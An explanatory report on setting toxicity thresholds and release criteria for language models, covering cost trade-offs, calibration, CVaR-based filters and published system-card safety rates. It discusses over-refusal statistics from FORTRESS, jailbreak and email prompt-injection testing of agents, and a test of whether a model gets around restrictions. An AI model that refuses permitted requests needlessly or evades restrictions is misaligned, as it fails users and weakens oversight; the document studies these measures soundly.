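A developer can compare the thresholds by deciding how many false blocks are as bad as one missed harm. If the answer is ten, the 25 missed harms and 198 false blocks at a threshold of 0.7 are together as bad as 25 × 10 + 198 = 448 false blocks.

| Cost of a missed harm | Total at 0.5 | Total at 0.7 | Total at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false block | 505 | 223 | 80 |
| 10 false blocks | 595 | 448 | 620 |
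| 50 false blocks | 995 | 1,448 | 3,020 |

The best threshold depends on how many false blocks the developer would accept to prevent one missed harm, but a rough estimate is enough. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 prevents 35 missed harms and adds 178 false blocks, or about five for each harm prevented. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 adds about 20 for each. So 0.9 is best if the developer would accept fewer than about five false blocks per harm prevented, 0.7 if it would accept between about five and 20, and 0.5 if it would accept more than about 20.

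Yue and Vance's figures for Detoxify allow the same calculation with real scores. When they lowered its threshold from 0.6 until it flagged as many comments as the crowd did, it caught 54.2% of the toxic comments instead of 34.8%, but its false-positive rate rose from 1.2% to 3.8%. With 7.6% of the comments toxic, the lower threshold added about 1.6 false flags for each extra toxic comment caught. If only 1% had been toxic, it would have added about 13.

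A general formula for the threshold follows if the score is calibrated, which means that among outputs with a score of $s$, a share $s$ is harmful. Let $c_{\text{block}}$ be the cost of a false block and $c_{\text{harm}}$ the cost of a missed harm. Blocking an output with score $s$ has an expected cost of $(1-s)\,c_{\text{block}}$, because it is acceptable with probability $1-s$. Letting it through has an expected cost of $s\,c_{\text{harm}}$. Blocking is cheaper when

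$$s\,c_{\text{harm}}>(1-s)\,c_{\text{block}}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s>\frac{c_{\text{block}}}{c_{\text{block}}+c_{\text{harm}}}$$

If a missed harm is as bad as ten false blocks, the threshold should be 1/11, about 0.09. If it is as bad as fifty, the threshold should be about 0.02. A threshold of 0.5 is right only when the two errors are equally bad, and 0.7 is right only when a false block is 2.3 times as bad as a missed harm, which few developers would claim.

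These thresholds are far lower than the ones in the invented example because the example's scores are not calibrated. Of the 312 outputs scoring between 0.5 and 0.7, only 15 (4.8%) are harmful. Between 0.7 and 0.9, 16% are. The formula gives the same answers as the cost table if the developer uses these percentages in place of the scores. If letting a harmful output through is ten times as bad as blocking an acceptable one, the developer should block any group in which more than 9% of outputs are harmful. That includes outputs scoring above 0.7 but not those between 0.5 and 0.7. If it is fifty times as bad, the limit falls to 2%, and the developer should block both groups.

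### What 0.7 means when toxicity is rare

Perspective API's scores are on a scale that assumes half of all texts are toxic, so they overstate the probability of toxicity wherever it is rarer. If a share $\pi$ of the texts is toxic, a score of $s$ on the half-toxic scale corresponds to a probability $p$ given by

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

If scores are calibrated on a set of texts of which half are toxic, a score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3 that a text is toxic. If only 1% of the texts being scored are toxic, those odds must be multiplied by 1/99, which gives odds of 0.0236, or a probability of about 2.3%.

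| Score on the half-toxic scale | Probability if 1% of texts are toxic | Probability if 30% are toxic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 79% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 98% |

An adversarial test might have 30% toxic outputs and ordinary use 1%. If half of the outputs scoring 0.7 are toxic in the test, only about one in 43 would be toxic in ordinary use. A developer who tunes a filter on the adversarial test will therefore underestimate the share of blocked outputs that are non-toxic in ordinary use.

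The correction also changes which threshold minimises the total harm from errors. If 1% of texts are toxic but the scores were calibrated on data in which half were, the best threshold is about 0.91 when missing a toxic text is as bad as ten false blocks, and 0.66 when it is as bad as fifty. A developer who used the uncorrected thresholds of 0.09 and 0.02 with Perspective API would block a lot of harmless text.

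All this assumes that toxic texts differ from those in the calibration set only in how common they are. A language model's outputs can also differ in style and subject, so it is safer to have people label a few hundred outputs with scores near the proposed threshold and count how many are harmful.

### Where 0.5 and 0.7 come from

Neither of the usual thresholds was calculated from the consequences of using it. In 2020, Gehman and colleagues labelled text toxic if it scored above 0.5 because they read the score as the probability that the text was toxic, so text above 0.5 was more likely toxic than not. Other researchers kept 0.5. *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety and security tests for language models, marks an output as unsafe at 0.5 but interprets the score as the share of human moderators who would call the text toxic.

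Interpreting the score as the share of readers who would object to a comment has a basis in how Jigsaw labelled its training data. According to ModsysML's *Google*, a guide for connecting Perspective API to a moderation tool, three to ten people rated each comment, and a comment that six out of ten called toxic got a label of 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 would then block comments that at least half of readers would object to. Hartmann and colleagues also reject this interpretation, because the score the API returns does not correspond to agreement among raters.

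The notes from Perspective API that ModsysML reproduces recommend that social scientists studying harassment experiment with thresholds of 0.7 or 0.9. For filtering training data, they recommend 0.9 or 0.95, because low thresholds increase the potential for bias. Welbl and colleagues filtered their training data at thresholds of 0.2 and below, and their model became worse at predicting text about and by minority groups. For moderation, the advice depends on staffing. A site with few moderators might hold only comments scoring 0.9 or more for review, while a large publisher might read everything and spend extra time on scores between 0.3 and 0.7, where the classifier is unsure. The notes also advise against fully automated moderation.

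None of this advice concerns the release of a language model. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the recommended thresholds had been validated for particular collections of text and tasks, but researchers applied numbers such as 0.7 elsewhere, often without reporting them. In a GitHub discussion about another toxicity classifier, someone asked whether to use 0.7, as with Perspective API. The answer was that 0.7 is a good starting point, but that the threshold would vary with the use and the tolerance for each kind of error.

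Even a well-chosen threshold can become outdated when the classifier changes. After the retraining that Pozzobon and colleagues detected in 2023, a developer would have had to lower a threshold of 0.75 to about 0.5, or one of 0.5 to about 0.25, to flag the same share of Gehman and colleagues' sentences as in 2020. The scores for threats and severe toxicity shifted even more than the toxicity score, so a criterion based on either would also have needed a new threshold.

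### A threshold for the maximum

To choose a threshold for a release test, a developer can start from the false-hold risk they will accept. Suppose that risk is 5%, the test has 1,000 outputs, and the scorer's false alarms are independent. By the false-alarm formula above, the scorer's false-positive rate $a$ then has to satisfy

$$(1-a)^{1000}\ge 0.95\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad a\le 1-0.95^{1/1000}\approx 0.00005$$

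That is a false-positive rate of about 0.005%, or one in 20,000. In the invented example, even a threshold of 0.9 has a false-positive rate of 0.2%, which is forty times too high. At that rate, an acceptable model would fail a 1,000-output test about 86% of the time. By the rule of three, confirming a rate of 0.005% takes about 58,000 acceptable outputs with no false positives.

A threshold high enough to meet this requirement will miss most harmful outputs. Suppose the scorer flags only 5% of them at that threshold. If a model produces 100 harmful outputs in the test, the scorer will flag at least one 99% of the time, provided its misses are independent. If the model produces five, the chance falls to 23%. The test would detect models that are often abusive but miss most of those that fail rarely, even though catching rare failures is the main reason to use a maximum.

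Human review avoids this problem because people read every output above the threshold and decide whether it is harmful. A low threshold adds to their work but doesn't by itself block the model's release. In the invented example, they would read 585 outputs at a threshold of 0.5 and 60 at 0.9. The testers can then set the threshold as low as the reviewers' time allows.

### Letting human ratings set the cut-off

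A developer can also calculate a filter's cut-off from human ratings with conformal tail risk control, the 2025 method from Chen and colleagues introduced above. They argue that a machine's score has no fixed meaning, since a sentence scoring 0.85 could be very toxic in a workplace and acceptable in a historical study. Their method therefore sets a limit on the CVaR of the human ratings and works out which machine score keeps the ratings within it:

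1. The model gives several responses to each prompt in a random sample of those the filter will face, and both the scorer and people rate every response.
2. For each possible cut-off, the developer records each prompt's worst human rating among the responses that score below it. If none remain, the rating is 0, because the model would decline to answer.
3. The filter uses the highest cut-off for which an upper confidence bound on the CVaR of these ratings is within the limit, both there and at every lower cut-off.

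Suppose one prompt has four responses, with machine scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and human ratings of 0, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.8. A cut-off of 0.2 keeps only the first response, so the worst human rating is 0. The worst rating is 0.4 with a cut-off of either 0.4 or 0.6, and 0.8 with a cut-off of 0.8. The scorer put the second and third responses in the wrong order, but the method works even with a poor scorer because raising the cut-off only adds responses, which can never lower the worst rating.

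For $n$ prompts, the upper bound is

$$\text{upper bound}=\text{estimated CVaR}+z\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\hat\sigma$ measures how much the tail varies and $z$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence. In another invented example, the developer wants the CVaR of the worst 10% to be at most 0.30:

| Cut-off | Estimated CVaR of human ratings | Upper bound | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.15 | Yes |
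| 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.32 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.47 | No |

The filter uses a cut-off of 0.4. The estimate at 0.6 is also below 0.30, but it is too uncertain to rely on.

In use, the model generates responses to a prompt until one scores below the threshold. If one in four responses does, this takes four attempts on average. A lower threshold makes the filter slower and leads to more refusals.

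Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 of Gehman and colleagues' prompts, with 40 responses to each from Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta. Detoxify stood in for the human raters, and the scorer was a version of Detoxify that the researchers had retrained on a deliberately unrepresentative sample. They used 60% of the prompts to set the cut-off and the rest to check it. The CVaR stayed within the limit, and the filter needed fewer attempts when the scorer agreed better with Detoxify's ratings. The experiment confirms the mathematics, but without human ratings it doesn't show how the method performs when people disagree with each other. The smallest tail they tried was the worst 10%. A 1% tail would contain only 60 ratings from the 6,000 prompts used to set the cut-off.

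A refusal counts as a toxicity of 0, so a release criterion that used this method would also have to limit how often the filtered model refuses.

### Adjusting the cut-off during use

A fixed cut-off can become too lax or too strict when users' prompts change. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, therefore adjust it after every prompt. Let $r$ be the worst human rating among the responses that the filter accepted, $\beta$ the share of prompts in the tail, $\alpha$ the limit on the CVaR, and $\gamma$ the step size. The update is

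$$\ell=\eta+\frac{1}{\beta}\max(r-\eta,\,0)\qquad\qquad\text{new cut-off}=\text{old cut-off}-\gamma\,(\ell-\alpha)$$

Here $\eta$ is a running estimate of the rating at which the tail begins, and $\ell$ is one prompt's contribution to the CVaR formula that Chatrath and colleagues use. After each prompt, the method also updates $\eta$ to roughly the value that would have minimized the total of $\ell$ so far.

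With the paper's main settings, the tail is the worst 15%, the limit is 0.10 and the step size is 0.05. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.06. After a harmless response rated 0.02, $\ell$ is 0.06 and the cut-off rises by 0.002. After a toxic response rated 0.60, $\ell$ is 3.66 and the cut-off falls by 0.178. Undoing the effect of that one toxic response takes about 89 such harmless responses.

The method makes no assumption about the prompts, so its guarantee holds even against an opponent who knows the current cut-off. Over $T$ prompts, the CVaR can exceed the limit by at most a constant divided by $\sqrt T$. The constant is so large that, with the settings above and a limit of 0.10, the bounds in the proof guarantee only a CVaR below about 0.26 after 10,000 prompts.

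The experimental results were much better than that. The researchers took responses from Llama 3.2 3B, another small Meta model, and made the stream more toxic over time, gradually in one version and in sudden jumps in another. The CVaR stayed close to 0.10 in both. For comparison, they set a fixed cut-off with the 2025 method on the first 1,000 samples, and this kept the CVaR well below the limit. The fixed cut-off was therefore too strict, so the experiment doesn't show that a fixed cut-off would let too much abuse through. The "human" ratings again came from Detoxify.

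The method would be harder to use in a real product because it needs a human rating after every prompt, which few products could pay for. User complaints cost less to collect, but they miss abusive responses that the user wanted. Hostile users could also make the filter stricter for everyone, since each toxic response they obtain lowers the cut-off that all users share. Pre-release testers would have to test the product at the highest cut-off the filter could reach, or their results might not apply if the cut-off later rose.

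### Testing a filter with its own scorer

Suppose a developer filters a model's outputs at a threshold $t_{\text{filter}}$ and then runs a release test on what gets through, with the same scorer and a threshold $t_{\text{release}}$ that is at least as high. Every output that reaches the test has already scored at or below the filter's threshold, so

$$\text{maximum toxicity}\le t_{\text{filter}}\le t_{\text{release}}$$

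and the model passes automatically, however abusive it is. In the invented example with 100 harmful outputs, a filter at 0.7 stops 75 and lets 25 through. The same scorer would find no output above 0.7 and give the system a perfect result. Reviewers who read only flagged outputs would have nothing to read.

Since every model would pass, a pass shows only that the filter is working and provides no evidence about the model. A failure would suggest a technical fault or a difference in scoring, such as the filter scoring single sentences while the test scores whole answers. If the release threshold is below the filter's, the system can fail, but the test still can't detect harm that the scorer rates as acceptable.

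The same problem occurs in weaker forms when the scorer has influenced the model earlier, for example by filtering its training data. Hartmann and colleagues also mention DExperts, a method for steering a language model away from toxic text. Researchers trained it on labels from Perspective API and then evaluated it with the same API. An error in the labels will tend to improve such a model's score, although the model doesn't pass automatically.

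A developer can test how abusive the model is by turning the filter off. To find out what users will see, the developer has to leave the filter on and either judge the outputs with a different scorer or have people read a random sample of what gets through. The unfiltered test matters most if other companies can get the model without the filter.

### Harmful answers and needless refusals

Models also refuse requests themselves, which causes a similar trade-off. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) measured both sides of it for 26 models. The test, from the data company Scale AI, pairs each of 500 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime with a benign prompt on a similar subject. For example, one adversarial prompt asks for a laboratory protocol for a nerve agent, and its benign counterpart asks for one for aspirin.

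For each adversarial prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a response contains specific harmful content. Three language models answered the questions by majority vote, and the tested model's risk score is the average percentage of "yes" answers. Its over-refusal score is the percentage of benign prompts it refused.

| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
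| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.7 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.7 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.6 |

The paper's abstract gives DeepSeek-R1's over-refusal score as 0.06, but even one refusal in 500 prompts would be 0.2. The detailed results show 0.60, which is three refusals. The last three models also differ by at most four prompts.

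These results date from June 2025, and developers have since released several newer generations of models. They also concern harmful help, not toxicity, but the tradeoff can be calculated in the same way. Suppose 10,000 requests on these subjects include 100 adversarial ones, and a risk score of 14.1 means 14.1 harmful answers per hundred adversarial requests. A developer who chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet over o1 would prevent about eight harmful answers and cause about 1,640 more needless refusals, or roughly 216 for each harmful answer prevented. That many refusals could be justified to prevent instructions for a nerve agent, but hardly to prevent a rude joke.

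Knight and colleagues found that models with lower risk scores usually refused more benign prompts. However, some models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, did comparatively badly on both measures, while Claude Opus 4 had a low over-refusal score and a fairly low risk score. A developer can therefore sometimes reduce both risk and over-refusal by improving the model or its safeguards, but not by changing the threshold.

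Strict refusals also achieve less when users can switch to another model. If an attacker could pick the most compliant of the 26 models for each prompt, the risk score would be 89.0, more than six times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone. This weakens the case for accepting many needless refusals in order to withhold information that other models give out. It is less relevant to a chatbot that posts in public, because an insult does harm where it is posted, even if other models would also write it.

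### Who bears the false blocks

The cost formula adds up errors that affect different people. Missed harms hurt the targets of abuse, false blocks affect users who did nothing wrong, and false holds take the developer's time and money. Developers therefore have a stronger incentive to avoid false holds than false blocks, which they may learn about only through complaints.

False blocks are also unevenly distributed. Jigsaw slides hosted by the conference organiser Data Council list three harmless sentences and the scores they got from a toxicity classifier trained without any correction for bias:

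| What the sentence is about | Score |
|---|---|
| The opening of a gay and lesbian film festival | 0.82 |
| The difference between being transgender and having a particular sexual orientation | 0.52 |
| The meaning of the word "Muslim" | 0.46 |

A filter set at 0.9 would let all three sentences through. At 0.7 it would block the one about the film festival, at 0.5 it would also block the one about transgender people, and at 0.4 it would block all three. Jigsaw tried to reduce the bias by adding harmless text from Wikipedia articles to the training data, but the bias persisted.

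An overall false-positive rate can hide such differences. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.7 blocks 198 of 9,900 acceptable outputs, or 2%. Suppose 5% of the acceptable outputs mention a particular minority or use its dialect, and the scorer wrongly blocks 10% of those. These would be about 50 of the 198 false blocks, or a quarter. The false-positive rate for the other acceptable outputs would be 1.6%.

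Raising the threshold would reduce these false blocks but also let through more abuse of the same groups, which scorers already tend to miss. A separate threshold for text that mentions a group has the same drawback, because insults against the group mention it too. Developers should measure both errors for each group before they set the threshold, and ask members of those groups how they would weigh the two.

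## What published release decisions use

When OpenAI and Anthropic release a model, they publish safety results in a document called a system card. Their main measure of hateful or otherwise harmful text is the share of responses that comply with the company's content rules. Both companies have released models that broke those rules on some test prompts, so neither requires full compliance on these tests before release.

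### OpenAI's safe completion rate

The main measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the safe completion rate, the share of responses and actions that OpenAI's policies allow. OpenAI took the prompts from difficult conversations in real use and chose cases that its existing models handled badly. It runs the test without the filters that protect the finished product, so the result describes the model alone. According to *Evaluations hub*, an unofficial copy of an OpenAI page about its tests, an automatic grader checks whether a response is unsafe and, separately, whether the model refused a harmless request.

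OpenAI introduced these prompts because its models were scoring close to the maximum on the older ones. A fixed pass mark would not have carried over, since a rate of 99% might be ordinary on the old prompts and excellent on the new ones. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with later ones, because its policies, graders and datasets keep changing.

OpenAI compares each model with its predecessor rather than with a fixed pass mark. It reports that Astra did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better across all its safety evaluations. The only hate result it singles out is from a test with images, where Astra scored lower than Sol, but the difference was not statistically significant. A difference can be real without being statistically significant. For example, if two models each answered 400 prompts and the violation rate doubled from 2% to 4%, the increase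 would not be significant under the usual test.

OpenAI also tested Astra on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Other language models had written these prompts to defeat earlier OpenAI models. The figures are the shares of prompts for which the model refused to give unsafe help:

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
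| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The confidence intervals published with these figures suggest about 400 prompts per category. Astra therefore gave unsafe help on around seven of the severe violence prompts and around 30 of the cybersecurity prompts. A zero-failure rule for any of the five categories would have stopped the release. (These tests measure harmful help, not toxicity.)

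One of OpenAI's jailbreak measures resembles a maximum. In longer conversations, an automated attacker that adapts to the model's answers gets $n$ attempts, and the model succeeds only if it stays safe in all of them. This is the complement of an at-least-one-in-$k$ measure. Astra improved on earlier models, but *GPT-6 Astra The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the system card, describes the result as far from 100% and concludes that anyone determined to jailbreak Astra will succeed. OpenAI released the model anyway, partly because it relies on other safeguards, such as classifiers, to stop attacks that get past the model.

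OpenAI takes the opposite approach in its simulated conversations about mental health and self-harm. The grader checks every reply, but OpenAI reports the share of replies that comply. If one reply in a 20-reply conversation encourages self-harm, the conversation counts as 95% safe.

### Anthropic's harmless response rate

Anthropic's main measure is the harmless response rate, the share of harmless responses to requests that clearly violate its usage policy. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports a rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 97.27% for its predecessor, Opus 4. The testers used only English prompts and judged one response at a time. The margin of error for Opus 4.1 is 0.29 percentage points. If that is an ordinary 95% interval, around 70 of about 5,500 responses were harmful.

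Later rates have both risen and fallen. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary, gives 99.78% for Opus 4.5 and calls the test saturated. *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives 97.84% for that model, 1.4 percentage points lower than Opus 4.6. Anthropic had added a category for illegal and controlled substances, so the drop may be partly due to the new prompts.

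Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 even though its harmless response rate was slightly lower than that of Opus 5. The *System Card* (2026) attributes the drop mainly to requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic judged its performance broadly comparable to that of Opus 5.

An overall rate can also hide a problem with hateful text. Suppose a test has ten equally large categories, and the rate of harmless responses falls from 99.5% to 96% in the hate category but stays the same in the others. Violations in the hate category become eight times as common, but the overall rate falls by only 0.35 percentage points. A reader who cares about toxicity therefore needs the rate for the hate category.

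The results also depend on where people use the model. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the model receives safety instructions, than through the developer interface without any instructions. A company that builds a product on the model can't assume that the claude.ai results apply to its product.

Neither company uses a maximum toxicity score as its main measure, though either could apply unpublished limits. Both have released newer models since September, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

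### Numerical limits for dangerous abilities

OpenAI publishes numerical limits for some dangerous abilities. For example, the limit for "High" capability is 31% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, and a smaller model called GPT-6 Sol scored 50.6%. The limit for "Critical" capability is 0.600 on a test of predicting how a modified virus shell will package its contents, and GPT-6 Sol scored 0.534. OpenAI treats the model as High but not Critical in biology.

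Crossing one of these limits required OpenAI to add safeguards, and people to judge whether they were sufficient, but it did not stop the release. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. For the cybersecurity rating of GPT-6 Sol and a smaller model, the group relied on the "totality of the evidence". OpenAI also runs "blocking" alignment evaluations on models like Astra before using them widely inside the company, but its description of them gives no passing score.

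The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, criticises Anthropic for relying on judgement in this way. He says that when a model reached the top of the formal tests for dangerous abilities, the company acknowledged that the situation was confusing and went ahead with the release. He accepts that a narrow pass can be valid but adds that "thresholds exist for a reason". If a perfect score wouldn't convince the developer that a model has a property, the developer needed a better test.

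His argument also applies to harmful text. A developer who would release a model with 98% or 97% harmless responses should be able to name a rate that is too low for release. Without that limit, a series of small declines could go unnoticed because each model looks broadly comparable to the last. If the rate fell by half a percentage point with each of six releases, the share of harmful responses could rise from 1% to 4% without any single comparison causing alarm.

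### From toxicity scores to policy violations

Earlier studies, such as DeepMind's in 2021, counted outputs that Perspective API scored above a threshold. Current system cards instead report whether a response broke a written policy.

Scale AI's retired *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard ranked eight models using only their high-harm responses to 1,000 adversarial prompts written by ten people. Reviewers sorted each response into "not harmful", "low harm" or "high harm", and three safety specialists had to agree before a response counted as high harm. That category could include hate speech but not conspiracy theories. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked best, with 8 high-harm responses, and GPT-4o ranked worst, with 67.

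A written policy can handle several cases that toxicity classifiers get wrong. Scale AI's policy allows a slur in a sentence that condemns the slur, and hateful speech in a historical account that criticises it. The policy counts detailed instructions for a crime as harmful even if they contain no rude words. Because the reviewer sees the prompt as well as the response, a refusal that repeats part of an abusive request doesn't have to count against the model.

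But, as with Llama Guard, the result depends on who writes the policy. Scale AI's rules count it as low harm when a model repeats offensive phrasing from the prompt without condemning it or adding anything new. The messages that Twitter users got Tay to repeat were a large part of the scandal, but under these rules they probably would not have affected Tay's ranking.

Outsiders also find it harder to check a policy violation rate than a toxicity score. Anyone with access to Perspective API could score the same outputs and compare the results, despite its silent updates. To reproduce OpenAI's safe completion rate, they would need its prompts, its policies and its grader. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, found no single safety protocol that developers of leading models apply consistently. Companies differ in their judges, the attacks they consider and the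 number of attempts they allow, so a model that one company rates 99% safe could be less safe than one that another company rates 97%.

Yes-or-no verdicts also don't record how severe a violation is, so a limit on their maximum can only mean allowing no failures. Grading harm on several levels, as Scale AI did, recovers some of this information and lets a developer set a different limit for each level.

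### How AILuminate turns rates into grades

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has something closer to a pass mark. Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, note that it grades safety relative to a reference model. Version 1.0, from December 2024, has five grades. The last column applies them to an invented test with 12,000 prompts, on which the reference model breaks the rules 240 times:

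| Grade | Rate of violating responses | Violations in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% | Up to 11 |
| Very good | Less than half the reference model's rate | 12 to 119 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference model's rate | 120 to 360 |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference model's rate | 361 to 720 |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference model's rate | Over 720 |

One bad output can change the grade only if the model is at the edge of a band. A model with 11 violations would drop from "excellent" to "very good" with one more, while a model with 60 could produce another 59 and keep its grade. Each violation counts the same, whether it is a mild slur or a death threat.

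The top grade, "excellent", requires a violation rate under 0.1%. In a test of 1,000 or fewer prompts, a single violation is a rate of at least 0.1%, so a model must have no violations to earn that grade. Small tests don't make the other grades stricter or looser in this way, but they do make them less reliable.

Relative grades also depend on the reference model. If MLCommons replaced it with one that broke the rules 120 times in the example, a model with 100 violations would drop from "very good" to "good" without having changed. This lets the standard rise as models improve, but a developer who requires a certain grade for release has to state the benchmark version. The benchmark doesn't specify whether a "good" grade is sufficient for a product.

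### Guidance from Singapore

Goh and most of her co-authors work for GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, and their paper gives practical advice on testing chatbots before launch. They score safety by the share of responses that are safe, and decline to recommend a general pass mark because acceptable risk depends on the product. For example, a maker of aircraft parts may worry a lot about wrong technical answers and little about hateful text, while a companion chatbot can get some facts wrong but must not be hateful.

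Goh and colleagues recommend that organisations use their first results as a baseline, read the failures by hand and decide what they can tolerate. This is practical for a team with no earlier data, but it conflicts with the principle that testers should set the release criterion before they see the scores. It would also set an easy target if the first version performed badly. A team could avoid both problems by using the first test only to plan, then setting a limit and testing again with new prompts.

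They also warn that a perfect score doesn't mean zero risk, and that a poor one doesn't have to prevent a launch if other measures, such as requiring users to log in, make attacks less likely. A strict limit on maximum toxicity doesn't account for such measures unless the test includes them.

They separate discriminatory language from outright hate speech, and suggest that the first might lead to a warning and the second to an immediate ban. A release criterion could make a similar compromise by allowing no confirmed hate speech and a low rate of discriminatory language.

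Laws and official standards could settle which measure to use by setting a pass mark. Ulurmak and Kurban cite the EU's AI Act and guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, as reasons to produce evidence about risk that people can interpret. A developer could meet that demand for clearer reporting with a rate, a maximum or both.

### A zero-failure rule in practice

A rule that allows no failures is easy to understand and to enforce. One confirmed abusive output is enough to fail the model, and the developer can't offset it by adding harmless prompts. The developer also doesn't have to announce that, say, three death threats in 10,000 responses are acceptable.

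Under this rule, a single mistake by the grader can hold up a release. In September 2026, OpenAI launched agents called dots, which run on Astra and work for long periods without supervision. OpenAI tested whether giving Astra more time made it more likely to get around restrictions. At a time limit of four hours, the automatic check flagged one sample in a test of blocked actions and one in a test with a tempting shortcut. People read both samples and found that they were false positives. Under a zero-failure rule without human review, either flag would have wrongly held up the release.

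False alarms also accumulate as a test grows. If each safe response independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a false alarm, a chatbot with no unsafe responses would have about a 20% chance of passing GovTech's test of 1,600 basic prompts. It would have practically no chance of passing the larger test of 33,600 prompts, which the testers made by applying attack templates to the basic ones.

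A developer that chooses the size of its own test has a reason to keep it small. Suppose a model breaks the rules once in 5,000 responses, and the developer wants to show that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. By the rule of three, this takes about 3,000 independent responses with no failures, and the model has only a 55% chance of passing. Testing 300 responses would raise that chance to 94%, but a pass would only show that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100.

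A rule that allows a few failures in a larger test removes most of this incentive. Each row of the table gives the same 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000:

| Failures allowed | Responses needed | Chance that the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 75% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 87% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 98% |

A developer with a good model now gains from testing more, but it has to choose the row in advance. If it started with 3,000 responses and switched to the next row after seeing a failure, a model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have more than a 5% chance of passing. The developer would also have to admit that it tolerates some failures, which is hard to defend for the worst kinds of abuse.

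Zero-failure results are also hard to compare when tests differ in size. All eight models on Scale AI's leaderboard would have failed a zero-failure rule with 1,000 prompts, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, which gave high-harm responses to 0.8% of them. GPT-4o gave such responses to 6.7%, but it would have had a 50% chance of passing a test with ten similar prompts. If it passed, a reader who saw only the verdicts could conclude that GPT-4o was safer than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

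OpenAI's worst-case jailbreak measure avoids this problem by giving a result for each number of attempts. Ulurmak and Kurban likewise recommend that researchers specify the number of attempts in advance and report results for that number. A developer can do the same with maximum toxicity by publishing how the highest score rises as the test grows.

### Fixes and retests

When a model fails a test, the developer usually tries to fix the problem by retraining the model, changing its instructions or adding a filter, then tests it again. Before OpenAI launched dots, people attacked it and found weaknesses in how it handled sensitive information and when it asked for the user's approval. OpenAI changed the rules on when a dot must ask for confirmation, which solved the problems in the selected scenarios it retested. It launched the product while still working on other known vulnerabilities, arguing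 that the remaining attacks needed a lot of preparation and were often hard to repeat.

A successful retest shows that a repair worked on the cases that prompted it, which developers need to know. OpenAI routinely repeats old attacks on new models, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). But the repair may have fixed little besides the old attack, just as training a model on its test prompts may improve little besides its answers to those prompts.

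The same problem affects comparisons between models. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 20 of 1,000 prompts, but on a different 20. If testers keep only the prompts that defeated the old model, the old model scores 0% and the new one 100%, although they are equally safe on the full set. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on fixed jailbreak prompts comes partly from this kind of selection. OpenAI acknowledges that the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models, and according to the commentary on the system card, Astra "gets to 'move last'".

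OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by taking half the prompts from an attacking model it had not used in training. This is a good check, but the published figures combine the two halves. Astra's 91.5% on cybersecurity could mean that it resisted 91.5% of the attacks in each half, or all the familiar ones and only 83% of the others. The figure for the unfamiliar half would be the better guide to future attacks. Astra's improvement in the longer conversations is stronger evidence, because all the attackers in them were new and quite different from those in training.

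New attacks also need enough variety. In another test of dots, OpenAI sent 500 emails in each of 100 runs, and 16,600 of the 50,000 emails were attacks. None succeeded. If the attacks were independent trials, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.02% on the success rate. But attacks in the same run share a setting and a history, so it is safer to count runs, which gives an upper limit of 3% on the share of runs with a successful attack.

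### Restricted releases

A developer who can't fix a problem in time can release the model to fewer people or with fewer functions. The clearest recent examples concern cybersecurity. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to selected security experts before offering it to subscribers, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic sells one model in two forms and provides the one with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5.2, only to organisations it has verified.

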